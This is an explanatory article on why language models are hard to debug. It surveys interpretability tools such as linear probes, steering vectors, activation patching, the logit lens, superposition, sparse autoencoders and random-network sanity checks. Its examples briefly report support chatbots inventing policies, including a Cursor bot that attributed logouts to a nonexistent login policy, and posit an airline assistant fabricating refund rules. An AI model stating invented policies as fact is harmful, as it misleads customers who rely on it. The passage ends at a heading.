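# Why language models' internal representations are hard to debug, and what interpretability offers practitioners

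## What debugging a text model would require

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Chat assistants, coding tools and much automated customer support run on such models. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and an automatic procedure tunes these until the network predicts a very large body of text well. Developers therefore don't write the rules by which the model picks its words. Interpretability research tries to understand how a trained network produces its output. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the internal computation. Much of the interest is practical, because people who ship software expect to be able to find and fix faults.

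### An ordinary bug, and the same bug in a model

Debugging a conventional program involves reproducing a fault, locating it, explaining it, patching it and testing the patch. Suppose a travel agency's program refunds a ticket 80 days after purchase, although the policy allows 30. A programmer enters the same order again and gets the same wrong result. She steps through the code with a debugger, a tool that halts a program and displays its variables, and finds a line that compares the age of the order with 90. Someone had typed in the limit for a different product. She changes 90 to 30 and runs the test suite to check that exchanges and vouchers still work as before.

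Suppose a language model now answers the customers in free text and writes that tickets are refundable for 90 days. The error is hard to reproduce because the software usually draws each fragment of text at random, according to the model's probabilities. The same question may get a correct answer four times and a wrong one the fifth, and a small change in wording can also change whether the answer is correct. The error is even harder to locate, because no line of code contains the number 90. An engineer can print every number the model computed, but the numbers are unlabeled. Fixing the error means changing weights that the model also uses for countless other answers, so no test suite can cover everything the fix might break.

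Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on the O'Reilly podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that models are "almost grown" and that his team hopes to inspect a running model much as a debugger shows the state of a running program. He added that fixing a model would still be harder than fixing a program, because a programmer who finds a wrongly set variable can simply correct it, while someone who knows exactly how a model goes wrong has to go back to training and guess which new examples would change its behavior.

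### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that passes text through a stack of similar layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) teaches beginners how a model arrives at "Rome" from the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum", so the whole prompt is about ten tokens long.

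The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of numbers, that serves as the model's starting point for the token. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a vector of 1,600 numbers for each.

The layers revise these vectors. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, with some technical steps left out, as

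h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l. The term a(i, l) comes from attention, which gives every position up to and including i a weight and adds in a weighted mix of their transformed vectors. This is how information about the Colosseum can reach the position of "of". Nothing flows back from later tokens to earlier ones. The term f(i, l) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Because each layer adds its output to what is already there, researchers call the running vector for a token the residual stream.

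After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. "Rome" has the highest probability, so the software appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that these additions make the score for "Rome" a sum of separate contributions, one from each component in each layer. The largest GPT-2 has 1,200 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and 48 feed-forward networks. An engineer can rank their contributions by size, but each contribution depends on what earlier components added, and the ranking alone doesn't explain why any of them is large.

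A language model's weights are the entries of its matrices, which stay the same for every input once training ends. Its activations are the vectors it computes afresh for each prompt. The weights are roughly like source code, and the activations are like variables during a run. Ten tokens in the largest GPT-2 produce 768,000 activation values in the residual stream alone (48 layers × 10 tokens × 1,600). Most interpretability tools examine activations, but a lasting change to the model has to be made in the weights, and a finding about activations doesn't automatically show which weights to change. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that swapping activations identifies where information takes effect during a run. The weights that are the source of that information may be elsewhere in the model.

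A transformer's vector for a word changes with context, whereas a variable in a program keeps its name and meaning. "Refund" starts from the same row of the embedding matrix in "I want a refund" and in "sale items carry no refund", but attention mixes in information from the neighbouring words, so the two vectors become different. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this effect in GPT-2, ELMo and BERT, and found that a single fixed vector per word explained, on average, less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors. Vectors for the same word were still more alike than vectors for different words, though less so in the upper layers. Watching single neurons does not solve the problem, because models appear to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

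### Explaining, detecting, steering and repairing

Real support systems have misstated company policy. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot used, so it may not have been a language model. The AI support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, is more likely to have been one. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the bot, signing as "Sam", attributed a wave of unexpected logouts to a new login policy that did not exist.

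For example, an airline's assistant that runs on a language model might write that customers can claim refunds up to 90 days after travel, when the airline allows none. Its engineers might achieve four things.

They might explain the answer. Suppose they find that a few components in the middle layers respond to the word "refund" by promoting stock phrases from retail return policies, and that switching those components off makes the 90 days disappear. This explanation is good because it correctly predicted the effect of a change. But it may not help them detect invented policies as they occur among thousands of other answers, because the same components may be just as active when the assistant quotes a genuine rule. Ameisen described a similar limit in his team's work on false statements about people. The team could see that the model's internal signal for a familiar name was on, but could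 not clearly tell from the model's internals whether what followed was fact or fabrication.

Even if the engineers find a pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies invented policies, they may fail at steering, which means altering the activations during a run to change the output. The pattern may accompany the invention without causing it, in which case altering the pattern would not help.

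Steering can also suppress a fault without repairing it. If the engineers add a correction to the activations and the assistant stops inventing refund rules, the weights are still unchanged, so the fault returns when the correction is turned off. The correction may also stop the assistant from stating the real baggage rules. A repair has to last, leave other behaviour intact, and remove the fault even on questions that nobody tried during development.

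Engineers do not always have to work through all four in order. They can repair the model by retraining it on corrected examples, without learning what went wrong inside it. They can also paste the airline's policy page into the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged but may be all the airline needs. A simple alternative like these is called a baseline, and an interpretability method has to beat it to be worth the trouble.

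### The basic instruments

**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The engineers collect activations h from answers that people have labelled as invented or genuine, and fit a vector of weights w and an offset b so that the score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

is high for invented policies and low for genuine ones. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary through the space of activations, and w is the direction perpendicular to it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method as a way to study what the layers of a neural network contribute. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the activations carry the information. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses it, and the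 probe may have learned the task by itself. One check is to shuffle the labels and train again: a probe that also does well on random labels is evidence of very little.

The usual measure of how well such a detector separates the two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three invented answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. To use the detector, someone also has to set a threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the invented answer at 0.4, a false negative, and wrongly flags the genuine answer at 0.6, a false alarm. When faults are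 rare, most alarms can be false. If 100 answers in 100,000 are invented, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

To steer a model, engineers replace an activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where the **steering vector** v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the activations separately over two contrasting sets of texts, here perhaps answers that admit uncertainty and answers that make up a rule, and subtract one average from the other. A probe's direction w can also serve as v. Ferrando and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a "sentiment" direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Engineers need to tune α because too small a value changes nothing and too large a value tends to spoil the text.

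**Ablation and patching.** Ablation removes part of the computation to test whether the output depends on it. Engineers can set a component's activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or remove a single direction u of length one from an activation h by computing h − (h·u)u. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. To test where a model holds the location of a landmark, Lincroft and colleagues run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save its activations. They then run "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome", and repeat that prompt with one activation replaced by one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Breaking a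 correct answer by swapping in an activation from another run tests whether a component is necessary.

Unlike probes, these experiments give causal evidence, but they are easy to get wrong. Zeros and random noise may put the model into a state that never occurred in training, so that the output collapses for reasons unrelated to the component. Averages can do the same: if a component's activations lie on a circle, as Rai and colleagues illustrate, their mean lies inside the circle, away from all of them. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes an important component seem unimportant. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, on models of up to 6 billion weights, that different metrics and corruption methods can lead to different interpretations.

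The **logit lens** takes the unembedding matrix W, which normally acts only on the last layer, and applies it to an intermediate activation h. It computes LayerNorm(h)·W, where LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step. The result is a ranking of tokens, as if the model had to answer at that layer. The method is quick and needs no training, but it can mislead. On BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the top token in more than half of the early layers is often the input token, apparently because those layers do not encode information in the format that W decodes. The ranking also shows only part of what an activation does. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower", yet patching that activation into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

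Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues gave the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting. One wrote a list of gendered pairs ending in "pilot:" and found "steward" ranked high before the last layer produced "co", presumably for "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model from this.

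### When an insight counts as actionable

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard for getting past that point. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. Actions are decisions by people, and they count only if people would not have made them without the insights. This condition is demanding, because even a correct account of the invented refund rule fails it if the airline would have pasted its policy page into the prompt anyway.

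Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. "Our findings could inform safer assistants" is at the bottom of the scale, and "subtract this vector at layer 20 whenever a customer asks about refunds" is near the top. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The layer 20 instruction has no validation until someone tries it on new questions and counts the errors. Orgad and colleagues cite a case that is high on both dimensions, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human players.

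When a method changes a model's output, they want it compared with ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), because comparing interpretability methods only with one another is "grading on a curve". They also ask whether unrelated behaviour stays the same, and whether the result holds for other inputs and models. Much current work falls short, and at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

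David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has argued that curiosity-driven research is worth doing because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues do not dispute this, and they accept that some of the work will have no use for years, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible.

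## Superposition: why one neuron does not stand for one concept

A transformer's feed-forward networks consist of neurons, units that each compute one number per token. Many neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The airline's engineers therefore can't count on finding a neuron that stands only for refund deadlines and watching when it becomes active. Some neurons in image classifiers respond only to one concept, such as curves or dogs' heads, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

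Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Their hypothesis builds on another conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. An activation h is then roughly a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. If the largest GPT-2 represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

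### When a toy network runs out of room

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up data whose features they knew. Each input was a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list x into m numbers and then restore it:

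h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the network uses the same column to read that feature back. Training minimised the squared errors, weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned to each feature.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to represent twenty features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. They varied the sparsity of the data and also trained a linear version without the ReLU. The linear network always kept only the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was active all the time, but as the features became rarer, it began to keep more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and at higher sparsity even the most important ones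 shared. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

A case with two features and one dimension shows why rarity matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for features that are independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If a network keeps feature 1 and always reads feature 2 as off, its expected squared error is p. It could instead store the features in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network reads both as off. Storing both features this way gives an expected squared error of 2p², which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 1%, the error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller.

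Recovering both features from the single number h depends on the ReLU. A purely linear readout of h recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

Elhage and colleagues found that the networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their toy setting. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the arrangement also depends on network width. Narrow networks represented some features with sizeable vectors and others with vectors near zero, although all the features were statistically alike, while wide networks represented every feature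 with a sizeable vector.

### Three features in a plane

The triangle is small enough to work through by hand. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of any two, w₁·w₂ for example, is −0.5. To read a feature, take the dot product of h with its direction.

| What is on | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
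| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2, with direction 1 projected out | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | 0, 0.75, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

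The last row shows the effect of a repair. Suppose feature 1 stands for retail return policies and feature 2 for baggage rules. The engineers want the assistant to stop borrowing from retail policies, so they ablate feature 1's direction, w₁. A customer then asks about baggage. Only feature 2 is on, so h = w₂. Removing the part of h that lies along w₁ turns (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87), and the reading for baggage rules drops from 1 to 0.75, even though the engineers chose the right direction for retail policies.

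Steering disturbs other features more than ablation does. Adding αw₁ to an activation changes the reading of feature 2 by α times the overlap, whereas ablating feature 1 reduces it by the overlap squared. If two directions overlap by 0.025, ablating one reduces the reading of the other by less than a tenth of a percent, but steering along it with a strength of 10 shifts that reading by a quarter of its full value. This may be partly why strong steering makes a model's text worse.

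### Why high dimensions have so much room

Two random directions in a plane usually overlap a lot. In 1,600 dimensions they usually overlap very little, because their dot product is a sum of 1,600 small terms, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. The typical overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is 1/√d, which is 0.71 for a plane and 0.025 for 1,600 dimensions.

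A great many directions can therefore fit in the same space if they are allowed to overlap slightly. A standard probability bound guarantees that d dimensions have room for at least e^(dε²/4) directions with no overlap larger than ε, so doubling d squares the bound if ε stays fixed. For d = 1,600 and ε = 0.2, where every pair is within 12 degrees of a right angle, the bound is almost nine million directions.

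Small overlaps add up, though. If fifty other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with a reading is typically about 0.18 (√50 × 0.025), which a threshold can mostly filter out. With a thousand active features, it is about 0.8, nearly as large as the signal. The hypothesis therefore needs sparsity, meaning that a sentence about baggage must leave most of the model's features off. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that under this condition a layer can hold exponentially many features in a form that a linear map can read. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the few active features in each activation can work with a width that grows in proportion to that number.

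Storing a feature is also easier than computing a new one. Shi and colleagues retrace a dispute about whether neurons can share computation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, and it did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the gain to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the gain disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it spread all 100 functions over the 50 neurons, using five to seven neurons for each. So neurons can share computation, but whether they do depends on the training loss.

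### Composition, and neurons that are merely rotated

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to distinguish superposition from composition. Suppose a layer of on-off neurons has to represent four shapes in four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It could also use eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and switch on one of each. This is composition, and it helps interpretability because people can learn the parts separately. Or the layer could number the sixteen combinations and write the number in binary, which takes four neurons. Olah calls such a dense code maximal superposition. A linear probe can't pick out most colours or shapes from it.

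Composition limits superposition because a layer can represent fewer features when they combine freely. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so the layer can represent at most m features. If no two features ever occur together, it can represent 2^m. Language is between these cases because its features combine, but only a few at a time.

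A probe can also mislead when applied to the sixteen-neuron code. A probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, yet Olah doesn't think such a network should count as having a "red" feature.

Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features represented by directions at right angles in a layer of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features. They also review work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that features can share a neuron because the random starting weights put them there and training did not separate them. This happened even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

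If the directions are only rotated, engineers who find the right one can remove it without affecting anything else, but under superposition, removing even the right direction also affects other concepts.

### Which word goes with which

A sum of feature vectors does not record how the features relate to each other. "Refundable before travel but not after" and "refundable after travel but not before" contain the same concepts, but they are opposite policies. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a network that represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. The network would represent a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck identically. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) recalls an earlier version of this problem from the 1980s, in which some neurons encode the x coordinate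 of a point and others the y coordinate. If the network is shown two points at once, the activity does not determine which x belongs to which y.

Language models do tell such sentences apart, so their representations must contain more than a list of active features. One possibility that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss is that a network multiplies each item by a different matrix before adding the results, so that the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. This preserves the order but gives every concept two directions, one for each position. They call these duplicates echo features.

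Echoes could explain why the best vector for detecting something is often a poor one for controlling it. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous token into the current one through a matrix A. Toxicity then appears along a direction v if the current word is toxic and along Av if the previous word was. A probe trained on a harmless function word at the end of a prompt would find Av and might detect toxicity well, but subtracting Av could have little effect on the output if the next word depends mainly on v. Wattenberg and Viégas call this speculation but consider it plausible given how attention works. They also warn that a transformer may store a relation across the vectors of several tokens, which an analysis of one vector at a time would miss.

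### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, we can try to recover that list by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that needs no labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models.

The first half, the encoder, computes a strength fᵢ for each unit, or latent, in the dictionary:

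fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c are what training adjusts. It minimises, on average over many tokens,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, so that the autoencoder reconstructs each activation from only a few. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

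The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many latents stood for concepts that were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When a latent they examined was strongly active, its concept was nearly always present. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent becomes active when its concept is present, which also matters if the latent is to be used as a detector.

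Some of the faults are visible in the training figures. The reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations, and the cause of a given error may lie in that part. Many latents were also dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest.

The penalty causes other faults because it is only a proxy for finding the model's real features. In the triangle example, describing w₁ + w₂ with two latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. The sum has length one, so a single latent pointing along it incurs a penalty of only λ. If features 1 and 2 are often on together, training therefore favours a latent for the combination, even though the network has no such feature.

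Absorption arises in a similar way. Every text about airline refunds is also about refunds. An autoencoder with a general "refund" latent and a specific "airline refund" latent can reduce the penalty on these texts by building the general direction into the specific latent and leaving the general one off. The "refund" latent then looks right in nearly every example but does not activate on airline refunds. Engineers who used it as an alarm would miss the cases they cared about. In later tests at Google DeepMind, plain linear probes were better detectors.

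In feature splitting, one feature of the model is split into several latents, such as separate latents for refunds in shops, travel and legal text. Disabling one latent leaves the others in place. A larger dictionary can split features further, and no size is known to be correct.

Shi and colleagues also list instability among the documented failures, meaning that training from different random numbers produces different dictionaries. This is unsurprising, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Some theorems guarantee recovery of the true directions, but only under assumptions about the data that nobody has verified for language models. An engineer who finds a suggestive latent should therefore check whether it also appears in a second training run.

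### Whether real models fit the picture

The claim that models represent every feature as a direction has not held up. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes this strong claim from a weaker one, that some features are directions. It cites evidence against the strong claim from studies in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arranged the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and from others in which models placed numbers along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers but accepts that single directions approximate some features well.

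A circle is less of a problem for detection than for steering. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a linear probe for "Monday" can work perfectly. But the vector that leads from Monday to Tuesday doesn't lead from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector moves every day forward by one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that the best probe direction for a continuous quantity rotated as the quantity changed.

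The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the features it doesn't cover. They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data each time. Whether a feature appears linear can depend solely on how it is defined. In a small transformer trained on games of Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Merullo and colleagues (2025) also found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rare pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. An airline and its refund deadline would seem to be a rare pair too.

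Representations sometimes add up as the theory predicts. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the model's activations for a picture of both, and ten further examples supported this. However, additivity doesn't show that a model has more features than dimensions.

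As evidence of superposition, *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites work with sparse autoencoders. Researchers extracted millions of interpretable latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, so the latents' directions must overlap. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and splitting and echoes would both inflate the count.

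Liu and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't depend on autoencoders. In their toy model, strong superposition makes the prediction error fall in inverse proportion to the width, an exponent of 1. Their fit to open-weight language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The match is encouraging, but Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't identify interference as the cause throughout the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

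Readable latents are not strong evidence either. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders whose directions were constrained to stay close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations for latents from language models whose own weights were random.

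## Explanations found in untrained networks

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each one separately for a change in signal while a photograph is on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant change, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The threshold was p < 0.001, so about eight voxels should have passed by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant. The correction was well known, but in the journal version Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*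 had not used it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) applies the idea to neural networks, replacing the salmon with a network that has random weights and has learned nothing. If a method returns a plausible explanation for such a network, a similar explanation for a trained network is weak evidence of anything the trained network learned. Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised BERT, an older text model from Google, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, but as with the salmon, none remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Other cases are harder, because the effects in a trained network are far above chance but no larger than those in a random one.

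### Saliency and attention maps

People who work with text classifiers usually meet word-level saliency first. A saliency map scores each word of the input by its importance for the output, and the software displays the scores as highlighting. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input:

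score of word i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the word's embedding and S is the output score.

Attention maps, which show how much weight an attention head gives to other positions when it mixes in their information, are easy to misread. The weights always add up to one, so even an untrained head produces a map. In the middle layers, the vector at each position already includes information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on "refund" doesn't show that the word itself mattered.

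Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the random-weight test for image classifiers, where saliency maps highlight pixels. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer down. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as the weights do. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random.

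A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the answer.

Such maps look convincing because they follow the outlines in the picture. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar images without using a model. Multiplying the gradient by the input can also make a map look convincing. If a white digit stands on a black background and black has the value zero, the product is zero throughout the background, so the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is random.

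Whether a saliency method fails these tests depends partly on the test images, so the earlier conclusions about individual methods are less firm than they seemed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

### Probes on random networks

Méloux and colleagues also trained linear probes for three tasks, each time on a trained model and on 100 random copies of it.

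The first task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Beating guessing was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. It may still have done so, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. The second task was to identify parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random copies.

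The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, one of a family of open research models. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the model's table of word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe after the random layers still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better, and their lead was statistically clear by the end of the network. Much of the location information that probes find in the model is therefore already in its embeddings.

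Probes can do well on random networks because the words in the input carry much of the information. The word "wonderful", for example, suggests a positive review. Even a random embedding matrix gives that word the same vector each time, and random layers scramble the vector without erasing it. The probe only has to learn which scrambled vectors go with positive reviews.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

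Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from copies with randomised parameters. For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, another language model read texts in which the latent was active and wrote a description of it. A model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were those on which the latent was active. The AUROC on this task is a common measure of interpretability.

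The results for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the trained network did better in the smallest models. A control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance. A random network can apparently yield describable latents without training, but only if each word keeps the same vector.

Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The AUROC doesn't capture this difference. An explanation such as "active on the word refund" is easy to verify, so it gets a high score even though a text search would find the same thing.

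In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted only the autoencoder. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 with full training, and 0.73 for targeted changes to the model's output, compared with 0.72. These results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the version that matched full training on interpretability let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a 37-degree turn is enough to reach an overlap of about 0.6 with almost any target.

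Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying, because they knew the true features. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known feature directions, with about twenty features active at a time and some features much more common than others. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 latents. All four reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for the cause of a rare fault. The data were unusually crowded, though. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions typically interfere with a reading by about 0.45, more than twice as much as fifty do in 1,600 dimensions. But crowding alone doesn't explain the failures, because one design recovered 99.9% of the directions when all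 features were equally common.

### What random weights preserve

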